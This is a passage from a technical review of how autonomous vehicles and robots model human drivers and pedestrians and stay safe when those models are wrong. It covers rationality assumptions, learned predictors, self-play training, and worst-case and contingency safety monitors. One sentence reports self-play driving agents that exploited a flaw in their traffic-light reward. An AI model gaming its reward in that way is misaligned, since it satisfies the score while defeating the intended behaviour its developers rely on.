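Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The robot had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the robot's model of the players from near-perfect piloting towards their real behaviour, the error in the inferred location shrank steadily. This is encouraging, but the robot had to estimate only one number, and the improved models were mixtures that already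 contained the players' real behaviour. An engineer who guesses at the cause of people's errors has no guarantee that the new model will be closer to how people really behave.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of deviation from rationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control over chance events. When the robot assumed that such a person was noisily rational, its estimate of their reward function could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person who takes a small reward nearby may not have considered a larger one further away, but the robot concludes that they value the two about equally. These results are compatible with the limit proved by Hong and colleagues, which allows large errors in the inferred reward when the model of the person is very inaccurate.

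Chan and colleagues also found that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's preferences than rational behaviour, provided the robot models the irrationality correctly. In one simulation, a robot had to work out which of four reward functions a merging driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars, whatever their preferences. When they planned fewer steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, while the others merged.

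| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss (lower is better) | Equivalent probability for the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

A blind guess among four candidates would be right 25 percent of the time, so the robot learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. Chan and colleagues also report that the robot often did not need an exact model of the bias. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness still gave better estimates than assuming noisy rationality. However, all the people in these tests were simulated and had one bias each. A robot working with real people, who have several biases at once, would first have to find out which ones.

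### Tests on recorded traffic

Recent studies have compared several of these assumptions with the behaviour of real drivers. Many use a quantal response equilibrium, in which each driver is noisily rational and expects the other to be noisily rational too. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) argues against giving each driver a fixed β. Its model learns a separate β for each distance to the point where the two paths cross, on the grounds that drivers choose differently as the risk of a collision becomes more apparent. This makes the amount of noise more realistic, but the model still treats drivers' errors as random.

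*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) tested the reward functions instead. It used recordings from German motorways to predict cut-ins, where a driver moves into a small gap and forces the car behind to brake. Only 4.4 percent of the cut-ins predicted by an earlier model, with rewards based on physical formulas, took place. For models that learned their rewards from the data, this figure rose to as much as 51 percent, and they detected up to 49 percent of the cut-ins that occurred. Since both approaches used a quantal response equilibrium, the improvement suggests that much of the earlier model's error came from the wrong rewards, not from the assumption of noisy rationality. However, the earlier model was designed for lane changes in general. Even the best version missed about half the cut-ins, far too many for a car that must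 get at least 10 out of 11 merges right.

*Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* provides the most direct test of whether drivers respond to each other's plans. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) model an encounter as a game in which each driver pursues their own goals and sees the others with a delay of up to three seconds. They fitted ten parameters for each of 819 vehicles recorded at four intersections in Washington, D.C. Including the delay significantly improved the fit, which supports the idea that drivers respond to what they saw a moment ago. The best-response model instead assumes that they respond to the car's actual plan.

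With its parameters fitted to each vehicle, the model reproduced the recorded paths with an average error of 1.00 metre. On 96 vehicles it had not been fitted to, and given only their routes, its error was 7.42 metres. In cross-validation, its error was 3.61 metres lower than that of SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, and 0.93 metres lower than that of a model based on inverse reinforcement learning. But it was only 0.33 metres lower than that of a version in which drivers planned independently, and 0.32 metres lower than that of one in which they cooperated. As in the highway merges that Schwarting and colleagues studied, modelling how drivers respond to each other helped only a little. Khakpour and colleagues use the equilibrium to compute how conflicts end, and do not claim that drivers solve games.

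The recordings were also not enough to determine an important part of the model, how much weight drivers give to avoiding a predicted conflict, probably because few of the encounters were close. When Khakpour and colleagues simulated tighter conflicts than any in the data, 43 percent ended in a collision. They eliminated these collisions by choosing the weights to meet safety and comfort targets and by strengthening the penalty for contact. These changes make the simulator safer, but they give a planner no information about how real drivers behave when a crash is close.

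## Do predictors learned from data remove the need to assume rationality?

Planners that treat people as rational, or as biased in some known way, all use a rule for how people's goals lead to their actions. Engineers can instead train a neural network on recorded traffic to predict what drivers will do next, without specifying a reward function or a β. Such a network can pick up habits and errors that nobody thought to model. But it learns only from the recorded situations, in which people were mostly reacting to other people.

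### Predicting several futures

The network takes in a map of the road and the recent movements of everyone on it. For each road user, it outputs several possible paths over the next few seconds and a probability for each. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log(probability the network gave to what the person did)

The loss is 0.36 if the network gave the actual path a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 if it gave that path only 0.1. A network that had to output a single path would tend towards an average, so at a fork where half the drivers go left and half go right, it would predict a path up the middle.

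Marginal prediction forecasts each road user's path separately. Suppose two drivers approach the same gap, and in the recordings one always goes while the other yields, with each driver going half the time. A marginal predictor gives each driver a 50 percent chance of going. A planner that multiplies these probabilities calculates a 25 percent chance that both go, although this never happened. Joint prediction assigns probabilities to combinations of paths, so it gives each of the two recorded outcomes a 50 percent chance.

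A planner also has to predict how its own choice affects the outcome. Plan-conditioned prediction adds the car's plan to the input and estimates P(u_H | x, u_R), so the planner can enter each candidate plan and compare the results. This replaces the best response, BR(u_R), which is computed from a reward function, with a prediction learned from data. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) makes such predictions by running a ten-second simulation in which a driving policy learned from recordings controls the vehicles. If one vehicle behaves differently, the others react to it within the simulation.

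Adding the plan does not always improve the prediction. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compared several ways of adding it and found that combining it with the other inputs early worked best. Two variants that added it later predicted worse than the same network without any plan.

### Mistaking correlation for response

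People tend to merge when the other driver is already making room. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recordings contain 100 encounters like the one in the merging example:

| The approaching driver | Encounters | People who merged | Merges after which the driver gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was already making room | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Was not making room | 50 | 2 | 1 |

The driver gave way after 49 of the 50 merges, so a predictor that cannot distinguish the two rows gives a 98 percent chance of yielding if the car merges. With the rewards from the merging example, the expected reward for merging is then 0.78. But if the car merged in all 100 encounters, the driver would give way in about 75 of them, and the average reward would be −1.75. Statisticians write the 98 percent chance, which comes from the recordings, as P(yield | merge), and the 75 percent chance, which the planner needs,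 as P(yield | do(merge)). The "do" means that someone imposes the merge whatever the circumstances.

If the input shows that a driver is slowing down, the network can separate the rows, but it then has only two merges from which to learn how the less accommodating drivers respond. People also rely on cues that a recording may not contain, such as a hand wave.

*Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) gives an example from real traffic. Two vehicles in parallel lanes slow down because a traffic light has changed, but the predictor cannot distinguish this from one vehicle causing the other to slow. A planner using its predictions could wrongly calculate that braking would make a neighbouring vehicle brake. The paper suggests first checking how likely a plan is in the given situation, because the network can predict reactions accurately only for plans that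 people are likely to follow. In the table, people merged in front of an unaccommodating driver only 4 percent of the time, so the check could flag that plan, but it would not predict what the driver would do.

A predictor can also get the direction of cause and effect wrong. Suppose the car is following another vehicle and plans to brake in two seconds. A network that receives the whole plan may predict that the vehicle ahead will brake, since that is usually why a follower brakes. *MotionLM* (2023) calls this use of the whole plan acausal conditioning and compares it with a temporally causal version, which at each step uses only what the car has done so far. On recorded interactions, the acausal version was slightly more accurate, with an average error of 0.590 metres for the best of its predicted paths, against 0.600 for the causal version. A developer who chose by accuracy would therefore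 pick the version less suited to judging whether a plan is safe. But the causal version does not solve the merging problem, because in that case the driver decides to make room before the merge begins.

Overconfidence of this kind can cause collisions. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) tested several planners 20 times each on merges from an on-ramp. Three that used plan-conditioned predictions collided in 15 to 25 percent of runs because the predictions were too optimistic. Another planner consistently overestimated the risk and drove too cautiously. The collisions fit the pattern in the table, but other flaws in the predictors could also explain them.

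### A direct comparison with the rational model

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared a rational model with learned alternatives on one driving task. ("HRI" stands for human-robot interaction.) The car starts in the middle lane of a three-lane road, ahead of a human driver, and two trucks block the middle and right lanes further on. The car gets the highest reward by merging left in front of the driver, who has to make room. The team designed the task so that the car's influence on the driver would matter. In an earlier version, the car approached from behind to make the driver move over, and almost any prediction led to the right plan.

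The human driver was a simulation that was given the car's plan, looked five steps ahead and maximised a reward with five features, such as making progress and keeping away from the other car. The rational model was built on exactly the same assumptions, so it only had to learn the weight of each feature. The main alternative was a neural network that predicted the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and the car's plan. A third approach, called model-free, learned by trial and error what the car should do, without predicting the driver's behaviour.

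| Method | Source of data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rational model | The car drives past at constant speed | Merges in front even without these data, and improves with them |
| Neural network | The same | Does not improve, and merges behind the driver |
| Neural network | The car's own driving, using the network's predictions | Does not improve |
| Neural network | The same, plus examples of the best possible driving | Approaches the rational model, with about ten times as much data |
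| Model-free | The car's own driving | Needs several orders of magnitude more data and never catches up |

The team first trained the rational model and the neural network on data from a person driving alone, so neither had examples of a driver reacting to another car. But the rational model included a preference for avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the driver would make room. The network predicted almost no reaction, and the planner let the driver pass. Collecting more data did not help, because a car that always waits collects no examples of how drivers react when it merges. The examples that did help came from a planner with access to the true model of the driver, which engineers do not have for real people.

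Swamy and colleagues then changed the simulated driver in eight ways that contradicted the rational model. One driver had blind spots, one looked only one step ahead, and one panicked and stopped when another car came too close behind. An aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the car. The rational model still did better than the network at first in all eight cases. With enough data, the network caught up in most cases but never overtook it.

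However, this was partly luck. The planner looked only a short way ahead and tended to undervalue merging. With the aggressive driver, the rational model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, so the car merged in front. This offset the planner's error and scored more over the whole drive. Swamy and colleagues expect that networks would usually outperform the rational model in other tasks, given enough data of the right kind.

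The rational model also tended to perform better with unfamiliar drivers. When the team tested models trained on the original driver with the altered ones, the network predicted slower drivers poorly because its training data did not include such behaviour. With the rational model, the car received a higher reward with these drivers than with the original, because their slowness made merging easier. For two of the altered drivers, who behaved much like the original, both models worked as well as before.

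These results are a weak guide to how today's predictors would perform. The network had only three layers of 128 neurons, and recent predictors learn from hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes. All the drivers were simulated, and most still maximised some reward. But with more recordings alone, the car would still have to predict reactions to manoeuvres that are rare in the data.

### Learning against copies of oneself

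A simulator can supply the missing interactions if its drivers react as people do. In self-play, one neural network controls every road user and learns by trial and error to increase each one's own reward. As the network improves, the simulated traffic around each road user improves too. Nobody has to specify how people behave, but the car learns to expect drivers who maximise rewards, so the assumption of rationality is now in the training instead of the planner.

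Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used this method in a simulator called Gigaflow. In under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, their agents drove 1.6 billion kilometres, with up to 150 agents sharing a map. They used no recordings of human driving. Each agent i had a reward of the form

R_i = sum over k of (w_ik × term k)

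The terms covered reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying traffic lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The weights w_ik were random and differed between agents, so some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each agent had access only to its own weights. The weights therefore acted as an internal state, θ_H, and the network had to learn to drive safely without information about the other agents' driving styles.

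The trained network outperformed the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one, which uses real road layouts and recorded traffic situations, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five. The other vehicles followed recorded human routes, but a simple formula set their speed based on the surrounding traffic. The benchmark therefore shows that the network can cope with unfamiliar drivers, but gives little evidence of how people would respond to it.

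In a separate test, the network averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Every road user was a copy of the same network, set to put safety first. The figure cannot be compared with human crash rates, because real traffic does not consist of copies of one network. The whole project was done in simulation and largely left out the problem of perceiving the road.

Copies of one network can also develop habits that work only among themselves. In the merging example, they could settle on the equilibrium in which the car merges and the driver brakes. They would then never crash into each other, but one might crash into a person who expects the car to wait. Random weights make such a habit harder to rely on, but they do not guarantee that the agents will learn people's habits.

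*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports this kind of problem in a system that its developers hope to use in Tartu, Estonia. They built on ideas from Gigaflow but did not match its benchmark results. Their agents relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, ignored stop signs, and exploited a flaw in the reward for stopping at traffic lights. The developers name scale as one of the main remaining challenges, but more training may not be enough. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that even after 100 billion training steps, a gap remained between how agents drove among copies of themselves and how they drove among vehicles that followed a standard traffic model. It recommends varying the reward weights, as Gigaflow did.

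### Keeping self-play close to human driving

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, take human habits from recordings instead. They first train a network, called the anchor, to imitate a small sample of human driving. Then they train a second network by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor:

loss = (self-play loss) + λ × (average KL divergence between the anchor and the new network)

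The KL divergence compares the two networks' action probabilities, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise, which is much simpler than Gigaflow's reward. The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the robotaxi company Waymo released for research.

The team tested each network on 10,000 scenarios not used in training. The network controlled one car, and all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The table shows how often the car caused a collision. It includes SMART, a network trained mainly by imitation.

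| Training | Human driving data | Collisions the car caused |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with an anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% |

Half an hour of recorded human driving cut these collisions by about two thirds, and more data made no clear difference. The small sample was enough because the agents learned most of their driving from about 63 years of simulated experience and needed the recordings only to choose among ways of driving that already worked. But adding the recordings also made the car leave the road more often, in 1.4 percent of scenarios with 30 minutes of data compared with 0.6 percent with self-play alone.

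People in a recording cannot react to the car, so the test is good at detecting a car that relies on others getting out of its way. But it cannot show whether a real driver would have braked, or whether the car could influence people when it needed to. Despite its title, the study did not include anyone driving alongside the car.

Researchers disagree about how much human data self-play should use. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, arguing that agents that only maximise rewards may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that imitation penalties keep agents from exploring beyond the recorded driving. *SHRED* (2026) also avoids human data, but it gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists different rewards, goals and ways of moving, whereas Gigaflow used one set of vehicle physics for all three. More realistic bodies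 and goals may make simulated pedestrians more varied, but the agents cannot learn from them which of several workable customs people in a particular city follow.

### What Waymo has disclosed

Research papers do not show which models robotaxis use on the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked at Apple and tested their system only in simulation, and the Tartu system had not yet driven in real traffic. Waymo (2026) has disclosed one model of human behaviour, the Reference Driver (ReD), which it developed with Delft University of Technology and uses to assess how well its self-driving system avoids crashes. The announcement does not explain how the self-driving system predicts people's behaviour or plans its own movements, so it is unclear whether the system assumes that people are rational.

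ReD simulates how a careful and competent human driver would respond to a dangerous situation, so engineers can compare the car's response with that driver's. An earlier Waymo model, NIEON, estimated when an attentive driver would react. ReD also predicts whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström et al., 2026), by four researchers at Waymo and three at TU Delft, describes how the model works. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that living things act to minimise surprise, in a technical sense that includes outcomes they do not want as well as ones they do not expect.

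The simulated driver judges another vehicle's distance and speed by how large it looks and how fast it seems to grow, and cannot detect very slow growth. It then predicts many possible paths for that vehicle. At first, most of these paths follow the rules of the road, but once the vehicle breaks a rule, the driver also predicts paths that keep breaking it. Surprise builds up while the current plan looks bad, and the driver makes a completely new plan only when the total passes a threshold. It compares only a limited number of options and needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

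The driver chooses the option with the lowest expected free energy:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well the expected outcome matches the driver's preferences, such as keeping up speed, staying in lane and avoiding a collision. Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn. The reward for the car that probed drivers' attention had the same two parts. In the collision tests, removing epistemic value made almost no difference. The modelled driver still maximises a score without it, so ReD keeps the idea of rationality but limits what the driver can perceive and how quickly and thoroughly they can plan.

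These limits help the model reproduce human crashes. In one simulator study, an oncoming vehicle drifted into the participant's lane at one of three angles. At the middle angle, most participants crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3 percent of runs. When Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many options, its crash rate fell to 51.6 percent. They had tuned the model by hand to match this study, but they also tested it, without further tuning, against data from a Canadian intersection study, which had 26 people per condition. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. In the harder condition, about a tenth of the participants crashed without noticeably reacting. The model crashed slightly less often than the participants did, possibly because it does not represent distraction.

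Matching human performance is a modest standard in some situations. A car required only to do as well as ReD could pass even if it usually crashed when an oncoming vehicle drifted across at the middle angle. ReD also assumes that other vehicles do not react to the driver. This is reasonable in the last seconds before a crash, but it means ReD cannot yet simulate two drivers negotiating a merge, which a planner would need it to do.

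Schumann and colleagues also tested ADAPT, an advanced predictor trained on recorded traffic, in the drifting-vehicle scenario. It did not capture human behaviour well, probably because its training objective was too simple and the recordings contained too few critical situations. They tested only one such predictor in one scenario, but any network trained on ordinary driving will have few near-crashes to learn from.

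## How can a robot stay safe when its model of people is wrong?

Every prediction method described so far fails with some drivers, and a planner can rarely identify those drivers in advance. In the merging example, if 1 driver in 10 is looking at a phone, a car that relies on the rational model averages −0.1 per encounter and a car that always waits averages 0. A car that could detect which drivers were looking at the road would average 0.9. Engineers have built several safeguards to achieve most of that gain without a perfect model of the driver.

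### Treating surprise as a reason for doubt

The rationality coefficient β normally describes the person, but *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats it as a measure of how well the planner's model explains what the person is doing. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but looks irrational to a robot that has not detected the spill. The planner assigns probabilities to about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after every movement it observes. When low values become more probable, the noisily rational formula spreads its predictions over more possible movements, and the robot keeps clear of a larger area.

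Suppose the merging car nudges towards the lane. The driver gets −0.2 for slowing down and −2 for holding speed, which brings the cars uncomfortably close. The planner considers only two values of β here, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| | β = 3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the nudge | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the driver holds speed after the nudge | 0.45% | 45.5% |
| Belief after the driver holds speed | 8% | 92% |
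| Chance that the driver brakes for a full merge | nearly 100% | 73% |

Before the nudge, the planner estimates a 97 percent chance that the driver will brake. That is above the required 91 percent, so the car would merge. If the driver holds speed after the nudge, the estimate drops to 75 percent and the car waits. If the driver slows down, the estimate rises to 98 percent.

The car would become just as cautious with a determined driver, or with one whose behaviour nobody had thought to model, because nothing in this calculation is specific to phone use. The planner that estimated attention, by contrast, needed a list of internal states. If 90 percent of attentive drivers slow after a nudge and 90 percent of distracted drivers do not, as in the earlier example, the car now averages 0.71 per encounter. It waits needlessly in 9 percent of encounters and still merges into a collision in 1 percent.

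However, the planner lowers its confidence in its model only after a person does something the model didn't predict. Any driver is likely to hold speed on an open lane, so a driver on the phone seems predictable until the self-driving car starts to move into the lane ahead. Even a β of zero gives this driver a 50 percent chance of braking, which is too optimistic for someone who has not looked up.

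### A drone, a coffee spill and a crowded room

Fisac and colleagues built their method for a small drone flying through a room where someone is walking. The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision is above 1 percent. To allow for the drone's own errors, it also keeps clear a box large enough to contain the drone however far wind or inertia pushes it off its planned path. Between observations, the belief over β slowly evens out, so old evidence counts for less and the planner can detect when a predictable person becomes unpredictable.

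The planner applies the 1 percent limit to the riskiest single moment on a path, not to the path as a whole. A path with a 0.9 percent risk at several moments would therefore pass, even though its total risk could exceed 1 percent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this check is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the same space. One version of the planner inferred β, while the others fixed it at 0.05 (almost no trust in the model) or 10 (almost complete trust).

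- When people walked straight to a goal the planner knew, all three versions were about equally safe and fast.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the planner did not know about, the version that inferred β kept further away from them than the other two and also reached its goal sooner.
- When people headed for a goal that was not on the planner's list, all three kept similar distances, but the version that inferred β was several seconds faster.

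The team also demonstrated the planner on a real drone flying around a walking person. In the replayed walks, nobody could react to the drone, which matches the planner's assumption that people ignore it. That assumption is cautious because a person who steps aside only increases their distance from the drone. A car that planned this way would never count on another driver to brake, so it would be safe with the distracted driver but would give up most tight merges.

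In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) made the method fast enough for several people. Their planner draws 8,192 samples of where a person may go, each with its own goal and β, and a graphics processor moves them all forward at once. It can update its prediction for one person about 125 times a second. They tested it on a wheeled robot moving at up to 1.1 metres per second among as many as five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room.

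With several people nearby, the predictions covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious. This is the freezing robot problem again, and it occurred at only about 0.1 people per square metre. Lu and colleagues reduced it by assuming that anyone the camera detected standing still would not move fast. This helps the robot get past people but leaves it less prepared for someone who suddenly sets off. They also saw near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people whose behaviour did not fit the model. People often adjusted to the robot, which the model does not represent.

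### Preparing for the worst a person could do

Reachability analysis replaces probabilities with a worst case. For each state, it asks how much clearance the robot can guarantee whatever the person does:

V(x) = max over u_R, min over u_H, of the smallest clearance in the next T seconds

If V(x) is zero or negative, the person could force a collision whatever the robot did. The set of all such states is the backward reachable tube. A safety monitor leaves the planner in control until the car reaches the edge of the tube, then takes over with the action that best preserves clearance.

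This protects the car from a distracted driver without having to estimate who is distracted. If the sensors are accurate, the guarantee covers every action within the limits the engineer has set for the person. But that includes actions that hardly anyone would take. Suppose a car has a barrier on its left and another car 1.5 metres to its right. If the other driver swerved towards it with a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the cars would touch in 1.2 seconds. Unless the car can brake or accelerate out of the way in that time, driving alongside puts it inside the tube.

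Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, observe that a car surrounded by other cars cannot rule out every crash, and that it could avoid being surrounded only by staying in the parking lot. In the merging example, a worst-case monitor has to allow for a driver who speeds up to close the gap, so if the gap is tight, the car waits for everyone and averages 0.

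Computing V is also slow. A robot cannot recompute it for each new scene, so Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, trains neural networks in advance to approximate it. The networks learn only a correction that lowers the ordinary distance to an obstacle, which makes the estimate more cautious. A network error therefore cannot mark the inside of a detected obstacle as safe, though it can still make the robot brake too early or too late. One of the methods handles robots whose motion takes up to 13 numbers to describe. Most of the excess caution comes from the choice of which human actions to guard against, and faster computation does not settle that choice.

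### Narrowing the worst case

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, keep the worst-case calculation but drop the human actions that a game-theoretic model rates as very improbable. Their monitor holds a joint belief about β and about whether the driver leads or follows. At each step, the monitor

1. updates this belief from what the driver has just done
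2. discards every path for the driver with a probability below 0.001
3. finds the strongest braking, acceleration and steering in the paths that remain
4. looks up the tube for a driver who can do anything within those limits.

If the driver behaves as the model predicts, the limits tighten and the tube shrinks. If not, β falls, all paths become about equally likely, and the monitor goes back to using the full worst case.

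The team simulated merges at a roundabout. The car's planner always assumed that the driver would follow, so the monitor had to catch its mistakes. The distracted driver kept the same acceleration and steering whatever the car did. The middle columns show the override rate, which is how often the monitor took control from the planner.

| Safety monitor | Driver who fits the model | Noisy driver | Distracted driver | Collisions |
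|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | 23.3 | 29.8 | 42.1 | none |
| Narrowed, with β inferred | 4.7 | 7.3 | 41.7 | none |
| Narrowed, without inferring β | not tested | not tested | 11.3 | 25% |
| Narrowed by a model in which drivers ignore the car | 24.7 | not tested | not tested | none |

Inferring β reduced crashes with the distracted driver. Without it, the monitor relied on the game model, intervened about a quarter as often and let the car crash in 25 percent of runs. The game model is needed too, as the last row shows. If a monitor assumes that drivers ignore the car, its predictions are wrong whenever one makes room, so it stays almost as cautious as a monitor that guards against the full worst case.

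The narrowed monitor raised the car's reward by 28 percent compared with the full worst case when drivers fit the model, and by almost nothing when they were distracted, as it should. The safety result is less certain than it appears in the table, because each figure in the comparison with the full worst case comes from only 20 runs. Twenty runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14 percent. The simulated driver was also distracted from the start, so the runs did not test a driver who first makes room and then looks down. Such a driver would have given the monitor good evidence that it could relax.

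Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 encounters between pairs of human drivers, treating one driver in each pair as the robot. The narrowed monitor classed fewer encounters as unsafe than the full worst-case monitor did, but it still classed some ordinary human driving as unsafe. So did a monitor that was given the strongest braking, acceleration and steering the other driver was about to use. Some of the caution therefore comes from the worst-case method itself, so a better model of people would not remove it.

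### Keeping an escape open

A driver deciding whether to merge can move up to the line, watch what happens, and keep enough road to drop back. Contingency planning gives a robot the same option. The planner computes one first segment that every version of the plan shares, followed by a separate branch for each intention the other driver might have. *RACP* (2024) sets up the problem, in slightly different letters, as minimising

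J_shared(first segment) + sum over intentions i of p(i) × J_branch(rest of the plan, i)

where J is a cost, p(i) is the probability of intention i, and the branches begin at the branching time t_b.

In the merging example, suppose the car loses 0.1 by keeping both options open, because it has to hold back a little. If the driver's reaction shows by t_b whether they are paying attention, the car merges ahead of the nine in ten drivers who are and drops behind the rest, averaging 0.8. If the driver has shown nothing by then, the car does best to wait, and it has still lost 0.1.

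According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the field, an early branching time t_b makes the car less cautious but is dangerous if the driver's intention is still unclear at that point. If the planner postpones branching beyond the end of its planning horizon, a single sequence of movements has to suit every intention, and much of the benefit of contingency planning is lost. Some planners branch when the predicted paths are far enough apart, or when the predictions are statistically distinguishable. Others choose t_b as part of the optimisation.

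A car's speed, acceleration and braking limit how long it can wait to see what another driver will do. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) finds the latest moment at which the car can still reach either the space ahead by accelerating as hard as possible or the space behind by braking as hard as possible. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If its lane ends in 100 metres, it has three seconds to find out what the driver will do before it must brake. It won't find out if it simply stays in its lane, so it may have to edge towards the next lane to see how the driver responds, as the probing planners did.

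The escape also covers only the intentions the planner has listed. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates the possibilities with a neural network instead of using a list. It samples several short first segments, each with a set of longer futures for all the vehicles, and looks for a plan that does well across the whole set. But if drivers who look at their phones during a merge are rare in the training data, few of the sampled futures will include one.

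The number of branches grows quickly with the number of drivers. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) simulates a car overtaking among four drivers with two possible intentions each, which makes 16 combinations. Its planner branches at four different times, as each driver's intention becomes clear, and completes the manoeuvre safely. A version with a single branching time and the same limit on computation did not finish. But the planner took a median of 2.14 seconds to compute a plan, during which a car at 20 metres per second covers 43 metres. In some simulated encounters, branching several times was also no better than branching once.

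### Using the costly model only when it matters

The safeguards so far add computation, and a planner that takes too long reacts late. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* asks when a costly model of the driver is worth its price. It gives the planner three:

| Model of the driver | Planning time, relative to the cheapest |
|---|---|
| Keeps going at the same speed and in the same direction | 1 |
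| Plans for their own reward, expecting the car to hold its speed and heading | about 2 |
| Responds to the car's actual plan (the best-response model) | about 4 |

The planner moves to a costlier model if

estimated gain in reward > λ × extra planning time

where λ sets the price of computation. Calculating the gain exactly would mean planning with the costly model, which would save nothing. The planner instead estimates how that model would change its current plan, using a simple approximation around the plan it already has. In an emergency it can jump straight to the best model, but it steps down only one level at a time.

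The team tested the method in three simulated scenarios, with 30 starting positions each. In one, the car had to merge into a gap that was too small unless the driver yielded, and only the best-response model predicted that the driver would. The switching planner used that model during the merge and models that needed less computation before and after. Its reward was close to that of using the best-response model throughout, with much less computation. A higher λ reduced computation further but made the car switch later, which lowered its reward. In another scenario, where the car had to make room for someone else, the planner's reward fell further below that of the best-response model at both settings of λ, because the benefit came several steps later and the planner considers only the next step.

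The method assumes that models requiring more computation are more accurate. That was true for the simulated driver, but the reverse is true for a driver on the phone. The model requiring the least computation correctly predicts that this driver will keep going, while the one requiring the most predicts that they will yield. A planner that switches to the most demanding model just as it begins to merge would be using the least accurate one when accuracy matters most. Switching therefore saves computation in ordinary traffic but does not protect against a wrong model, so the car would still need a safety monitor.

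### Guarantees that rest on rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye wanted a safety guarantee that does not depend on predicting people or counting crashes. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show statistically that a car is a thousand times safer than that, a company would need to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software. A simulator does not solve this, because even if it reproduces how people react to the old software, it may be wrong about how they react to the new software.

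Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat the right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident you can, as long as you do not cause another.

The first rule requires a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

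d_min = v_r × ρ + ½ × a_accel × ρ² + (v_r + ρ × a_accel)² / (2 × b_min) − v_f² / (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. The formula assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_max, and that the rear car accelerates by at most a_accel during the response time and then brakes at b_min or harder. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, a_accel is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8, the distance is 56.5 metres.

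Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every driver follows these rules and limits, nobody crashes. The car checks its duties towards each vehicle separately and follows the strictest one, so its computation, unlike the game-theoretic planners', stays manageable in heavy traffic.

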